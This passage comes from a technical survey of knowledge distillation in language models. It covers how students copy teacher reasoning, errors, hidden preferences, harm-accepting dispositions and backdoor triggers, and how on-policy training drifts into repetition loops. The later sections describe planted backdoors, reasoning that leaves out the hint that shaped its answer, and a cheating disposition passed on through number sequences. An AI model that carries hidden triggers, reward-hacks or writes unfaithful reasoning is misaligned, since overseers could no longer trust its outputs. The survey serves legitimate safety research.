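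Another student's responses didn't grow by a fixed multiplier either. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 4,600 long solutions. Its responses became about 6 times as long on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and 19 times as long on the harder AIME problems. So this student wrote more on harder problems, at least between benchmarks. Human reaction time is also an imperfect standard, because a problem that takes a person a long time may be easy for a language model.

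Hu and colleagues suggest that the difference between teacher and student comes from the training signal. Reinforcement learning rewarded R1's long reasoning only when it led to a correct answer, while the imitation loss weights a filler phrase and a crucial step equally. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by weighting the two differently.

### Reasoning as decoration

A student that writes reasoning may also not use it. The loss for an answer $a$ depends on $\pi_S(a\mid q,r)$, where $q$ is the question and $r$ the reasoning. If the question alone is enough to predict the answer in the training data, a student can set

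$$\pi_S(a\mid q,r)=\pi_S(a\mid q)\quad\text{for every } r$$

and lose nothing. It still learns to write plausible reasoning, because the loss covers those tokens too, but nothing requires the two to be connected. Asked whether someone with back pain would enjoy picking strawberries, such a student can associate "pain" with "no" and write a sensible explanation that plays no part in the answer.

In *SCOTT*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether a student's answers depend on its reasoning by randomly replacing half the tokens in that reasoning before the student answered. When the student had trained on explanations written by people, its accuracy on a set of commonsense questions fell by only 1.1 points. To make students use their reasoning, the researchers had the teacher also write reasoning that led to a wrong answer, and trained the student to give that answer when it received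 that reasoning. The student could then no longer predict the answer from the question alone. Students trained this way relied more on their reasoning and were about as accurate as those trained without the wrong-answer examples. Larger students were more accurate but relied less on their reasoning.

Training on a teacher's reasoning can improve a student's answers even when the student doesn't use reasoning to reach them. In *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024) trained small models on the teacher's reasoning, placed either before or after the answer. A student that answers first can't use reasoning it hasn't written yet. On commonsense questions, GPT-2 scored 63.1% when trained without reasoning, 67.2% with reasoning before the answer and 70.9% with reasoning after it. Shuffling the words of the reasoning made little difference when it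 came after the answer (69.6%) but lowered the score to 34.6% when it came before. The reasoning apparently helped by exposing the student to relevant words during training. The drop to 34.6% shows that text before the answer can affect it, though a student trained to write shuffled text may fail for many reasons.

Models can learn this habit directly from some training text. When a teacher model can't solve a problem, developers often show it the correct answer and ask for reasoning that leads to it. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured the harm using Qwen3-8B as both teacher and student. The model wrote solutions to the same 935 problems with and without the answer in view, and the researchers kept only solutions that reached the correct answer.

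| Training solutions | Accuracy on MATH-500 | Accuracy on AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Written without the answer | 95.1% | 71.7% |
| Written towards the answer | 78.9% | 44.4% |

Solutions of the second kind often state the answer in the first fifth of the reasoning and then justify it. The student trained on them did the same on new problems, where it had no answer to start from. It gave its answer that early in 48.7% of responses, compared with 36.5% for the other student. Most of the harm came from the instruction to reason towards the answer. When the prompt showed the answer but used a neutral instruction, accuracy fell by about one point. Lee and colleagues found no loss on multiple-choice tests of knowledge, where the student doesn't have to derive anything.

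### Reasoning that matters but contains more errors

Other distilled students do depend on the reasoning they write. In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) asked models for an answer before and after reasoning on multiple-choice questions. Students of R1 changed their answer in 65% of cases, compared with about 25% for instruction-tuned models and for models trained by reinforcement learning. The students were less certain of their initial answers, which left more room for reasoning to change them.

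Reasoning can influence a model's answer without accurately describing how the model reached it. In a second test, the prompt included a hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion. In some student models, the reasoning steadily raised the probability of the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

Training on a stronger model's explanations can improve a model's answers while making its reasoning less accurate. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on a stronger DeepSeek model's explanations of medical exam questions. Its accuracy, measured on the most common of 64 sampled answers, rose from 74.7% to 84.1%. But the share of its reasoning steps that a judge model marked as containing a factual error also rose, from 30.6% to 50.3%. The teacher's rate was 17.3%. Two clinical experts who labelled 450 steps without knowing their source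 each found an increase of about 13 percentage points. Errors also increased on questions that the model answered correctly both before and after training.

Jiang and colleagues found evidence against the simplest version of the idea that this apparently decorative reasoning follows an answer the model has already chosen. Before any reasoning, the distilled student gave its answer less probability than the original model did (0.64 against 0.75), and it settled on an answer later. Most of the accuracy gain came from questions where the correct option was already the original model's second choice. A small shift in probability can change which of a few options ranks first, but it doesn't supply the medical knowledge needed for each sentence of an expert's explanation.

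The pattern didn't hold in every test. Errors didn't increase on a set of school science questions, and a weaker student, Mistral-7B, improved in both its answers and its reasoning. The risk seems greatest when a student can write like an expert and a short answer leaves most of the explanation unchecked.

Tests on single steps give mixed results. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (*Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, 2025) changed the numbers in one step and measured how far the probability of the final answer moved. They did this both with the earlier steps intact and with the numbers in those steps changed too. For a 7-billion-parameter student of R1 on AIME problems, the average effect was about 0.03, and only 6.4% of steps had an effect above 0.3. But on easier problems, over 30% of the steps of Kimi-K2.6, a far larger model, had almost no effect on the answer, so distillation isn't the only cause of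 such steps.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, instead deleted one sentence at a time. This changed the answer 91% to 93% of the time on school mathematics for two R1 models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters. Basu and Chakraborty describe these models as products of reinforcement learning, though the sizes match those of R1's distilled students.

The two findings can both be true. Long solutions to competition problems contain checks and repetitions, and removing a check from a correct solution doesn't change the answer. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) likewise found that reasoning models often settle on an answer well before they stop writing. A model can also depend on its written steps without being good at solving the problems. Nemotron-Ultra, another model in Basu and Chakraborty's tests, changed its answer after 89% of deletions but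 was right on only 43% of the problems.

### What large gains on hard problems show

The strongest evidence against pure mimicry is that distilled students solve problems they couldn't solve before. Li and colleagues trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 17,000 of R1's solutions. It then solved 17 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024, up from 5. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model can't raise its score by sounding confident. The model's score on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench also rose, from 48.9% to 57.0%. The on-policy students described earlier made large gains in mathematics too.

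To find out what the student had learned from, Li and colleagues damaged the training solutions in different ways and trained a new student on each version.

| Training solutions | Average on four mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.2% |
| Correct | 66.3% |
| Ending in a wrong answer | 63.1% |
| Without sentences containing words such as "wait" | 63.0% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
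| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| All steps in random order | 56.1% |
| Two thirds of steps deleted | 53.5% |

The student in the last row used words such as "wait" 45 times as often as the original model and wrote 9 times as much, but scored slightly lower. The students that trained on wrong answers or mostly wrong digits kept much of the gain, so the gain can't have come from correct arithmetic in the text. They seem to have learned to try an approach, check it and go back if it fails.

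For a language model, writing intermediate results before the answer is both a style and a skill, because each result becomes part of the context for the next step. Using numbered lists didn't similarly help the models that imitated ChatGPT, because a list couldn't supply a fact they lacked.

The base model still matters, as Llama-3.1-8B gained little on olympiad problems from the same kind of training. Across students, the gains were about as large as those from giving the original model 2 to 16 attempts and counting the problem as solved if any attempt was correct. It is therefore unclear whether distillation adds ability or makes existing ability more reliable.

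Gains of this size show that the student's computation responds to the problem and reaches the right answer more often, but it may still differ from the teacher's computation. R1's students became more accurate, but their effort tracked difficulty less closely than comparable models' effort did. The medical student model chose better answers while making more false statements. A correct answer also doesn't show which of the written steps produced it. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) notes that earlier studies of long and short training solutions changed what students learn from but didn't determine what the students' weights retain.

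## Learning the teacher's flaws and hidden traits

Matching its teacher well can make a student worse, because the student also learns the teacher's mistakes and habits that nobody meant to pass on. If a teacher always mistranslates a particular idiom, the student with the best imitation score will mistranslate it too.

### Teacher hacking

Let $\rho$ be the distribution of responses that developers actually want, such as the summaries that careful human experts would write. The teacher's distribution $p_T$ only approximates it. Tiapkin and colleagues write $p_S^{(k)}$ for the student's distribution at step $k$ of training, and say that teacher hacking occurs if, as $k$ grows,

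$$\mathrm{dist}\big(p_S^{(k)},\,p_T\big)\ \text{decreases while}\ \mathrm{dist}\big(p_S^{(k)},\,\rho\big)\ \text{increases.}$$

Suppose experts would answer "yes" to a certain kind of question 60% of the time, the teacher does so 80% of the time, and the student starts at 40%. As the student moves from 40% to 60%, it gets closer to both the teacher and the experts. Past 60%, it keeps getting closer to the teacher but moves away from the experts.

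On real tasks, the distance to $\rho$ can't be measured because nobody knows how likely the experts are to produce each possible output. Tiapkin and colleagues therefore replaced the experts with a third model, the oracle, and treated its outputs as the truth. The oracle was Flan-T5-XL, which has 3 billion parameters. The teachers and students were smaller T5 models with 77, 250 or 800 million parameters. The tasks were summarising news articles, translating English into German and following written instructions.

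The teacher and student first trained on the oracle's responses to between 25,000 and 100,000 prompts, depending on the task. These responses were the only information either model received from the oracle. The student then trained on the teacher's full probabilities, using 200,000 to 500,000 prompts and up to 50 passes through the data. On held-out prompts, the researchers tracked the student's distance from the teacher, which training is meant to reduce, and its distance from the oracle, which is the real measure of success.

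When a 250-million-parameter student trained on a fixed set of responses from an 800-million-parameter teacher, its distance to the teacher on the summarisation task kept falling, but its distance to the oracle fell at first and then rose. The same happened with reverse KL and with a symmetric variant of KL. When the teacher or the student generated new responses for every pass, both distances kept falling. The fixed dataset did no harm in the first one to three passes.

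A student that hacks its teacher keeps getting closer to it, even on new prompts, so a held-out test of agreement would show only progress. In ordinary overfitting, by contrast, the student matches the teacher on its training prompts but not on new ones. This distinction was less clear in some runs. With the smallest student and the 250-million-parameter teacher, the distance to the teacher levelled off instead of falling. Tiapkin and colleagues still count this as teacher hacking, although their definition requires a decrease.

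The students trained on the fixed set followed their teacher too closely only in comparison with their own earlier versions. Students trained on fresh responses ended up closer to both the teacher and the oracle, so closeness to the teacher alone can't explain the harm. The harm depends on what the student picks up from the teacher, which the experiments don't identify.

### The warning sign and the variety of prompts

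With fresh responses, the distance $D$ to the teacher followed a polynomial convergence law,

$$D(k)\approx C\,k^{-\alpha},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \log D(k)\approx\log C-\alpha\log k,$$

which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, for example, four times as much training would halve the distance. With the fixed dataset, the curve left this line when teacher hacking set in. Developers can measure $D$ without an oracle, so they could fit a line to the early part of a run and treat a departure from it as a warning. The warning is not specific, though, because overfitting would also bend the curve.

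It can also fail to show differences that matter. Tiapkin and colleagues kept the total number of responses constant but used half or a fifth as many prompts, with two or five responses to each. The training loss and the distance to the teacher hardly changed, but the student ended up further from the oracle. A developer without an oracle would have seen nearly the same curves for both datasets. Prompt variety had almost no effect on translation, possibly because the sentences in that dataset are short and similar.

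Enlarging the dataset with two or three responses per prompt reduced both distances. Mixing in fresh text from the student also helped. When the student generated 10% of the training batches, the distance to the oracle levelled off instead of rising, and at 50% the problem disappeared. On-policy distillation should therefore be fairly safe from this form of teacher hacking, but it has a different problem, student-induced teacher hacking, in which the student generates text that makes the teacher's scores unreliable.

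### What the teacher gets wrong

A teacher can also lack part of the task altogether. Hara and Hino (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*, analyse this case mathematically. A simplified version shows the main idea. Let the true output be $t_0=t+m$, where $t$ is the teacher's output and $m$ is a part it misses. If $m$ averages zero and is independent of everything the teacher and the student $s$ compute, then

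$$\tfrac12\mathbb{E}\big[(t_0-s)^2\big]=\tfrac12\mathbb{E}\big[(t-s)^2\big]+\tfrac12\mathbb{E}\big[m^2\big].$$

If the part missing from the teacher contributes 0.20 to the true error and training reduces the student's distance to the teacher from 0.30 to 0.01, the true error falls from 0.50 to 0.21 and can't go below 0.20. Hara and Hino proved a similar result for a class of two-layer networks. A larger missing part raises the true error but doesn't affect training or the distance to the teacher. Under teacher hacking, the true error rises instead of stalling. If the student is too small, its distance to the teacher stays high as well. The distinction matters because a larger student can't make up for what the teacher lacks.

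Large language models have flaws of this kind. *Distillation Traps and Guards*, a 2026 paper, reports that on some tasks the teacher gave an incorrect solution a higher likelihood than a correct solution to the same problem more than half the time. Doubling the teacher's size lowered this rate by only a few percentage points.

Students may even pick up a teacher's mistakes more readily than its correct answers. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, trained over 4,000 models on images, sound and text. They compared how closely students and control models agreed with the students' teachers. Some controls were trained without a teacher, and others were trained to imitate a "teacher" that gave every class the same probability. Distillation often raised agreement only slightly. When it raised agreement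 substantially, the increase was usually larger on inputs that the teacher got wrong.

That asymmetry is probably due in part to agreement having less room to rise where the teacher is right. If a control model already agrees with the teacher on 90% of the inputs the teacher gets right and 40% of those it gets wrong, agreement can rise by at most 10 points on the first group but by up to 60 on the second. The result still shows that students copy errors, which matters to anyone hoping distillation will filter them out. The uninformative "teacher" also often improved accuracy more than the real one, so better accuracy isn't good evidence that a student learned what its teacher knows.

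### Subliminal learning

A student can also learn traits that, unlike wrong answers, are not visible in the teacher's text. Cloud and colleagues described this in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. They told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed every response that contained anything except numbers and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the rest. The student then named the owl as its favourite animal much more often than a control student trained on numbers from the ordinary model. Preferences for other animals and for trees also transferred, as did misaligned behaviour, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The owl preference did not pass from GPT-4.1 nano to a Qwen model.

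A toy network shows how this can happen. Let the logit for the number 372 be $w_1+w_2$ and the logit for "owl" be $w_1$. Training the teacher to have a preference for owls raises $w_1$ by 0.1, which raises both logits. A student that starts from the same weights and copies only the logit for 372 has to raise $w_1+w_2$ by 0.1. Gradient descent divides this increase equally between the two weights, so $w_1$ rises by 0.05, and the student's logit for "owl" rises half as much as the teacher's did. If the logit for "owl" depended on a third weight instead, the student would still learn to match the logit for 372, but its logit for "owl" would not change.

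Cloud and colleagues proved a general version. Let teacher and student start from the same weights, and let the teacher take one small step $\Delta_T$ that lowers some loss, such as the loss on "My favourite animal is the owl". On any other text its outputs change by about $J\Delta_T$, where $J$ contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. If the student takes a small gradient step of size $\eta$ to reduce its squared distance from those outputs, the step is

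$$\Delta_S=\eta\,J^{\top}J\,\Delta_T,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta_S\cdot\Delta_T=\eta\,\|J\Delta_T\|^2\ge 0.$$

If the student and teacher start from the same weights, the inner product of their update steps is a square, so it can't be negative. The student's step therefore lowers the owl loss or leaves it unchanged, whatever text the student trains on. With different starting weights, the product can have either sign.

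The theorem covers only one small training step on the teacher's exact outputs, whereas the students in the experiment took many steps on filtered samples. It also sets no minimum size for the effect, which could be close to zero. The theorem alone would have given little reason to expect that training on lists of numbers could noticeably change a model's favourite animal.

### How much a shared base model matters

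The theorem and the failed transfer to Qwen suggested that the teacher and student must come from the same base model. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that this is because only networks with similar internal structure connect the same preference to the same shift in outputs. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested the condition on small open models from the Pythia and OLMo families, again using number sequences. The table gives the share of students whose preference for the target animal exceeded that of every control, and the median gain in probability among those students.

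| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

A shared base model therefore helps transfer a great deal but is not required. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after the students had trained for so long that they had become worse at ordinary text, so these results may overstate how much transfer happens in practice.

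The signal can be as simple as how often each number appears. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that had the same overall frequencies, Pythia students still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference, while OLMo students acquired 5% to 36%. Earlier researchers had found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect in larger chat models, so the order of the numbers seems to matter more in some models than in others.

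On-policy distillation removed the advantage of a shared base model. Students wrote ordinary text, a teacher that preferred bears scored it, and the preference passed to the student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. This is easier to explain than learning a preference from numbers, because the teacher's probabilities include one for "bear" at every position, so the word is part of the training signal even if it never appears in the text. When Tang and colleagues excluded animal names from a version of the loss that used the teacher's top 10 tokens, most of the transfer disappeared.

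Unrelated text can transmit skills as well as preferences. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to predict the outputs of a small random neural network, a skill that no model could have picked up from existing text. They then trained a student from the same base model on the teacher's word lists and everyday answers, with all digits removed. The student's predictions explained 38% of the variation in the network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher. The skill transferred only when the student was trained on the teacher's token probabilities. The predictions of a student trained on sampled tokens explained none of the variation, although that student did learn to answer in the right format.

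In another experiment, the same researchers shifted a teacher's internal activations to make it cheat at a computer chess game, then had it write number sequences. A student trained on these sequences and the teacher's probabilities tried to hack the game in 58.3% of attempts, compared with 10.9% for the original model. A tendency towards reward hacking can thus spread through distillation even when the training text contains no examples of it.

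Researchers disagree about what the student learns. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, another 2026 paper, describes earlier evidence that instructing a teacher to love owls acts like adding a single vector to its activations, and that training gives the student a similar vector. This explanation fits simple preferences well but fits the random-network skill less well, because the best single vector Dubiński and colleagues could find matched the student on familiar inputs but explained only 11% of the variation on unfamiliar ones, compared with the student's 29%.

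### Imprinting through correct answers

Developers train models on correct solutions from a stronger model far more often than on lists of numbers. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) asked whether these solutions also pass on the teacher's disposition. They used 22 short scenarios to make one version of Qwen3-32B more willing to accept harm to people for the sake of its task, and another less willing. On ManagerBench, where a model must choose between its goal and avoiding a risk to people, the first version avoided harm in 24.9% of cases and the second in 56.3%. The two scored almost the same on knowledge and reasoning.

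Both teachers, along with the original model, then answered science and mathematics questions. Tang and Yen kept only correct answers and used the same questions for every teacher, so the resulting datasets contained no harmful requests or refusals. The students came from different base models than the teachers. Two of them avoided harm at these rates after training:

| Student | Harm-accepting teacher | Original teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
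|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.0% | 45.6% | 58.7% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 28.1% | 44.7% | 51.5% |

The students' accuracy on new science questions barely depended on which teacher they had. An agreement score would be nearly as uninformative, because the two altered teachers predicted different next tokens at only about 2% of positions, mostly on everyday words such as "how" and "hold". Yet these few positions account for a large part of the disposition, though not all of it. When Tang and Yen left them out of the loss, the difference between the two students fell from 27.7 to 19.6 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B and from 23.5 to 9.5 for Granite. Leaving out equally many random positions did not shrink either difference much.

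Other remedies also failed to remove the difference between students of the harm-accepting teacher and students of the original one. The difference persisted when another model rewrote the solutions. On-policy distillation, in which the students wrote all the text themselves, still produced a difference of 7 to 9 points. Training the students afterwards on preferences for safer answers made all of them avoid harm more often, but students of the harm-accepting teacher still avoided it less often than students of the original teacher.

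The effect was weaker with Mistral teachers, and one of the three students hardly showed it with them. The teachers also had no consistent influence on how often students complied with openly harmful requests. The students learned something close to the specific trade-off that Tang and Yen had trained into the teachers, rather than a general willingness to do harm.

### Backdoors that become narrower or broader

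A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model behave differently when its input contains a trigger. In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) trained teachers from three model families to refuse any request containing the string "tq". Some teachers learned the rule with the string at random places in the request, others with the string at the end. Each then taught a smaller model from its own family using 3,000 prompts, 150 of which contained the trigger.

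Counting refusals on triggered prompts can't show whether a student learned the teacher's rule, since it might refuse after any odd string. Sumit and colleagues therefore also tested six other two-letter strings and defined selectivity as

$$S=A-\frac16\sum_{j=1}^{6}C_j,$$

where $A$ is the refusal rate with "tq" and $C_j$ the rate with the $j$-th other string. A perfect backdoor has a selectivity of 1, and a model that refuses after every odd string has a selectivity of 0.

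| Family and trigger position | Model | Refuses after "tq" | Refuses after other strings | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, random | Teacher | 96% | 51% | 0.45 |
| | Student | 16% | 19% | −0.03 |
| Gemma, random | Teacher | 100% | 14% | 0.86 |
| | Student | 79% | 26% | 0.54 |
| Llama, end | Teacher | 100% | 71% | 0.29 |
| | Student | 97% | 6% | 0.91 |

The Qwen students in the table failed to learn the backdoor, the Gemma students learned a broader version of it, and the Llama students learned a much narrower one. All nine students were less selective than their teachers when the trigger appeared at random positions, but every Qwen and Llama student was more selective when it appeared at the end.

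A student is unlikely to learn a precise rule from a teacher that doesn't have one. To find out where the rule came from, Sumit and colleagues trained more students on the same prompts without a teacher, using human-written answers and the fixed refusal for the triggered prompts. With the trigger at the end, the Llama students trained this way learned the backdoor from 150 examples and reached a selectivity of 0.89, almost the same as the distilled ones. The Qwen student, the smallest of the three, needed a teacher. Its selectivity was 0.51 with one and 0.01 without.

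The training prompts also determined where the trigger worked. Gemma teachers that had learned the trigger at the end of a request still refused 44% to 89% of the time when it appeared in the middle, but their students refused only 10% to 14% of the time. An auditor who tested these students with the trigger in the middle would wrongly conclude that distillation had removed most of the backdoor.

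### Why some traits transfer and others don't

A student can therefore inherit less from its teacher than its match score suggests, as with the Qwen backdoor, or more, as with the preference for owls. What it inherits depends partly on what the training examples themselves teach. When Sumit and colleagues used no triggered prompts, the students' selectivity was practically zero in every family. But Dubiński and colleagues did pass on a backdoor without showing the student the trigger. Their teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained only on the teacher's number sequences answered in French for 23.5% of such prompts and for none with men's names.

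Several differences between the two experiments could explain this. Dubiński and colleagues used the same base model for teacher and student, 90,000 sequences instead of 3,000 prompts, and a different kind of trigger. Given the earlier results, the shared base model is the most likely explanation, but nobody has varied these conditions one at a time.

The student's starting weights also determine which hidden abilities it keeps after it learns to match the teacher almost perfectly. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) used a teacher trained only on English. One student started as a model that knew both English and Korean, and the other with random weights. Both learned to match the teacher on English and Korean text until the distillation loss was close to zero. When the researchers then trained both students on Korean, the bilingual one recovered the language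 quickly, while the other learned it about as slowly as the teacher did. The bilingual student had learned to produce the outputs of a model that knew no Korean without losing its own knowledge of the language.

The same difference can make it harder to restore an ability that developers have suppressed. A little fine-tuning usually brings such an ability back. When Lee, Foote and colleagues distilled a model with a suppressed ability into one with random weights, the new model behaved the same but relearned the ability much more slowly. A suppressed ability may leave too little trace in the outputs for a student with random weights to learn it. Such a student also lacks the shared connections that let the owl student turn numbers into a preference, so the result needn't conflict with subliminal learning, in which hidden properties do reach the student.

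Some trained models are better at passing on traits than at acquiring them. Tang, Anand and Paulo distilled a preference for bears between versions of Pythia saved at different points in its original training. Teachers saved after 2,000 steps passed the preference to students saved much later. Late teachers had a stronger preference than early ones but passed almost none of it to students saved after 2,000 steps. A failed transfer to one student therefore doesn't show that a teacher's outputs are harmless to another.

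## Raising agreement through repetition and length

On-policy distillation largely avoids the teacher hacking that Tiapkin and colleagues found with fixed datasets, because the student keeps producing new text. But the student can also lower the measured divergence by writing text that makes the next token easy for both models to predict, even if the text is useless. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mismatch Matters*, call this student-induced teacher hacking. In their experiments, the student repeated the same words in a loop, often until the response reached its length limit.

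### How a loop removes the correction

Suppose a student ends a solution with "I hope it is correct" and, instead of stopping, writes the sentence again.

1. At first the teacher disagrees. If the student gives the first token of the repeat a probability of 0.60 and the teacher gives it 0.10, the advantage is −1.79, which is a strong correction.
2. After several repeats, the prefix itself predicts the next token, so both models give another repeat a high probability.
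3. The two distributions become nearly identical, and the KL divergence falls towards zero.
4. The advantage shrinks too. If the student gives the next token 0.99 and the teacher gives it 0.98, the advantage is only −0.01, so the update does almost nothing to get the student out of the loop.

The second step is a general property of language models. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) describes it as self-reinforcement, meaning that the more often a sentence has appeared, the more probable another repeat becomes, especially if the sentence was probable to begin with. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) found that ten repeats made a sentence much more probable in every model it tested, including models with 30 billion parameters, so a larger teacher is susceptible too.

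A loop can lower the divergence of the whole response, not just of its last tokens. Suppose one student writes ordinary answers of 500 tokens that diverge from the teacher by 0.05 per token, for a total of 25. A second student never answers the prompt. It always enters a loop that the teacher would enter with a probability of 0.001, then continues it for 7,000 tokens at a divergence of 0.0004 each. Entering the loop adds 6.9 and continuing it adds 2.8, for a total of 9.7. The second student therefore has the better score, both in total and per token.

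### Loops in a trained student

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model without chat training, on mathematics problems with Qwen3-8B as the teacher. On a fixed set of prompts, the share of the student's rollouts that contained loops rose from 16.8% before training to 48.4% after. Its average accuracy on nine mathematics benchmarks was 6.9% both before and after. The average response grew from 13,465 to 22,395 tokens, and 65.5% of responses did not give a final answer in the required format.

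To measure how repetition affects the scores, the researchers took loops from the student's rollouts and built prefixes that repeated them different numbers of times. They compared the student and teacher on the same tokens after each prefix. Sixteen repetitions reduced the KL divergence by a factor of 63 and made the teacher more confident. In one rollout that repeated "You are a helpful assistant", the two models' top predictions agreed at every position, and the median divergence was 0.0004.

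In a second test, Yu and colleagues cut off the student's looping responses 200 tokens after the loop began and had the teacher continue them for 256 tokens. They counted the loop as preserved if at least 80% of the eight-token sequences in the continuation had already appeared near the end of the student's text. The teacher preserved the loop in 93% of cases. This figure may overstate how often the teacher would stay in the loop in normal use, because the teacher always chose its most likely token, which itself tends to produce repetition.

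Some of the loops consisted of fluent text. One student repeated a sensible paragraph about the domain of a logarithm 399 times. Another answered a physics question correctly, then invented and answered 149 more. A filter for garbled text would have missed both, but would have caught a third response that repeated a line of job titles and dates 1,322 times.

The same pattern appears outside mathematics. In *AuXSpec*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) distilled a model that writes formal descriptions of what a program should do. The student's next token matched the teacher's top choice 90.7% of the time before a loop and 98.9% of the time inside one. The loss per token fell from 0.136 to 0.019. Training used this loss as the penalty, so tokens inside a loop received about a seventh of the usual penalty. From step 51 onwards, looping responses made up 43% to 51% of the text the student generated.

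Yet in that experiment, loops accounted for only one of the 60 specification problems that the student lost the ability to solve. Most of its failed answers were short enough to finish but did not compile. A large share of looping text is therefore evidence that the agreement score is unreliable, but not that the loops caused the drop in accuracy.

*SWE-OPD* (2026) similarly reports that GLM-4.5-Air became much more repetitive while training on coding tasks, even though its distillation loss fell overall. The same loss function improved a Qwen student, and GLM-4.5-Air did not become repetitive when trained with a different loss function, so the problem depends on the combination of models and training method.

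### Why training can strengthen a loop

The whole-response example shows that looping can give a better score, but it does not explain how training leads a model to loop. The standard procedure credits each token only for its own advantage, so the token that begins a loop gets no credit for the easy agreement that follows.

Training can still strengthen a loop once it has begun. If the teacher gives another repeat a probability of 0.99 and the student gives it 0.90, continuing the loop has an advantage of $\log(0.99/0.90)=0.10$ and leaving it has an advantage of $\log(0.01/0.10)=-2.30$. The update therefore makes the student more likely to continue. This is accurate imitation at that prefix, because the teacher is more likely than the student to continue.

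Luo, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying OPD*, seem to have observed this effect in three pairs of models, with students of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Training went well at first. Then, within about 30 steps, nearly all responses began to hit the length limit, and the share of highly repetitive responses rose from almost zero to between 30% and 60%. Luo and colleagues counted a long response as highly repetitive if a standard compression program could shrink its last 10,000 characters more than tenfold. Repetition and length jumped at the same point on held-out problems, where accuracy fell sharply.

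Repetitive tokens had larger advantages than other tokens throughout training, but at first they were too rare to matter. After the collapse they made up about 30% of all tokens, and their average advantage was 4 to 9 times that of the rest. To describe the feedback, Luo and colleagues split the update into two parts:

$$g=\mathbb{E}_{h\sim d_S}\big[\mathbf 1\{h\notin R\}\,\Delta(h)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{h\sim d_S}\big[\mathbf 1\{h\in R\}\,\Delta(h)\big].$$

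Here $d_S$ is the distribution of prefixes that the student produces, $R$ is the set of prefixes in repetitive text, and $\Delta(h)$ is the average update at prefix $h$. As the student repeats itself more, the second part grows, which makes further repetition more likely. This would explain why the change is so sudden.

Large advantages inside loops seem to conflict with the near-zero divergence that Yu and colleagues measured, but the two may occur at different stages. While the teacher assigns the next repeat a higher probability than the student does, the update pushes the student further into the loop. Once the two probabilities match, the update neither pushes the student further nor corrects it. Competing explanations for the growing length include a mismatch between the tokens that end a response, which *When EOS Tokens Disagree* (2026) examines, and the implicit reward that Cui and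 colleagues describe.

Luo and colleagues' remedy, Stable-OPD, adds two terms to the distillation loss:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{OPD}}+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{solutions}}+\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_S\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The first addition trains the student on complete, correct solutions to the same problems, so some of the training text always ends properly. The second penalises the student for moving away from a reference model, such as its own starting version. On six mathematics benchmarks, Stable-OPD raised the smaller student's average score from 28.9% to 36.1% and the larger student's from 43.8% to 47.6%. Repetition stayed near zero with one teacher, but with another it rose slightly in the later part of training.

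It is unclear from the scores how much of this improvement came from preventing loops. With a different teacher, the smaller student scored 28.0% with ordinary distillation, 29.7% with only the penalty added, and 35.7% with both the penalty and the solutions. Most of the gain came with the solutions, which could also have taught the student more mathematics.

### Training where the models disagree

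If agreement can rise without the student improving, a developer might train only where the two models disagree. Yu and colleagues tested this by ranking positions by how much the two models' log-probabilities for the sampled token differed. Training on the 60% of positions where the models matched best raised their student's accuracy from 6.9% to only 7.2%. A student trained on the 20% where they matched worst reached 14.6%.

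The method itself causes part of this contrast. The standard update is proportional to the advantage, so positions with the smallest advantages would produce little change even if they all contained good text. Training on matched positions can also help. In a second pair, whose models were more alike from the start, training only on the best-matched 60% of positions raised accuracy from 37.1% to 42.2%.

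Selecting the worst-matched positions did not prevent loops either, and the average response grew to 29,655 tokens. Yu and colleagues therefore treat two kinds of disagreement separately.

**Excess tokens** are tokens that the student gives more probability than the teacher does. They appear often in the student's text, and their penalties have no upper limit. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5, its advantage is −3.9 when the teacher gives it 0.01 and −13.1 when the teacher gives it 0.000001. In the researchers' training run, the 1% of tokens with the most negative advantages supplied nearly half of the total gradient.

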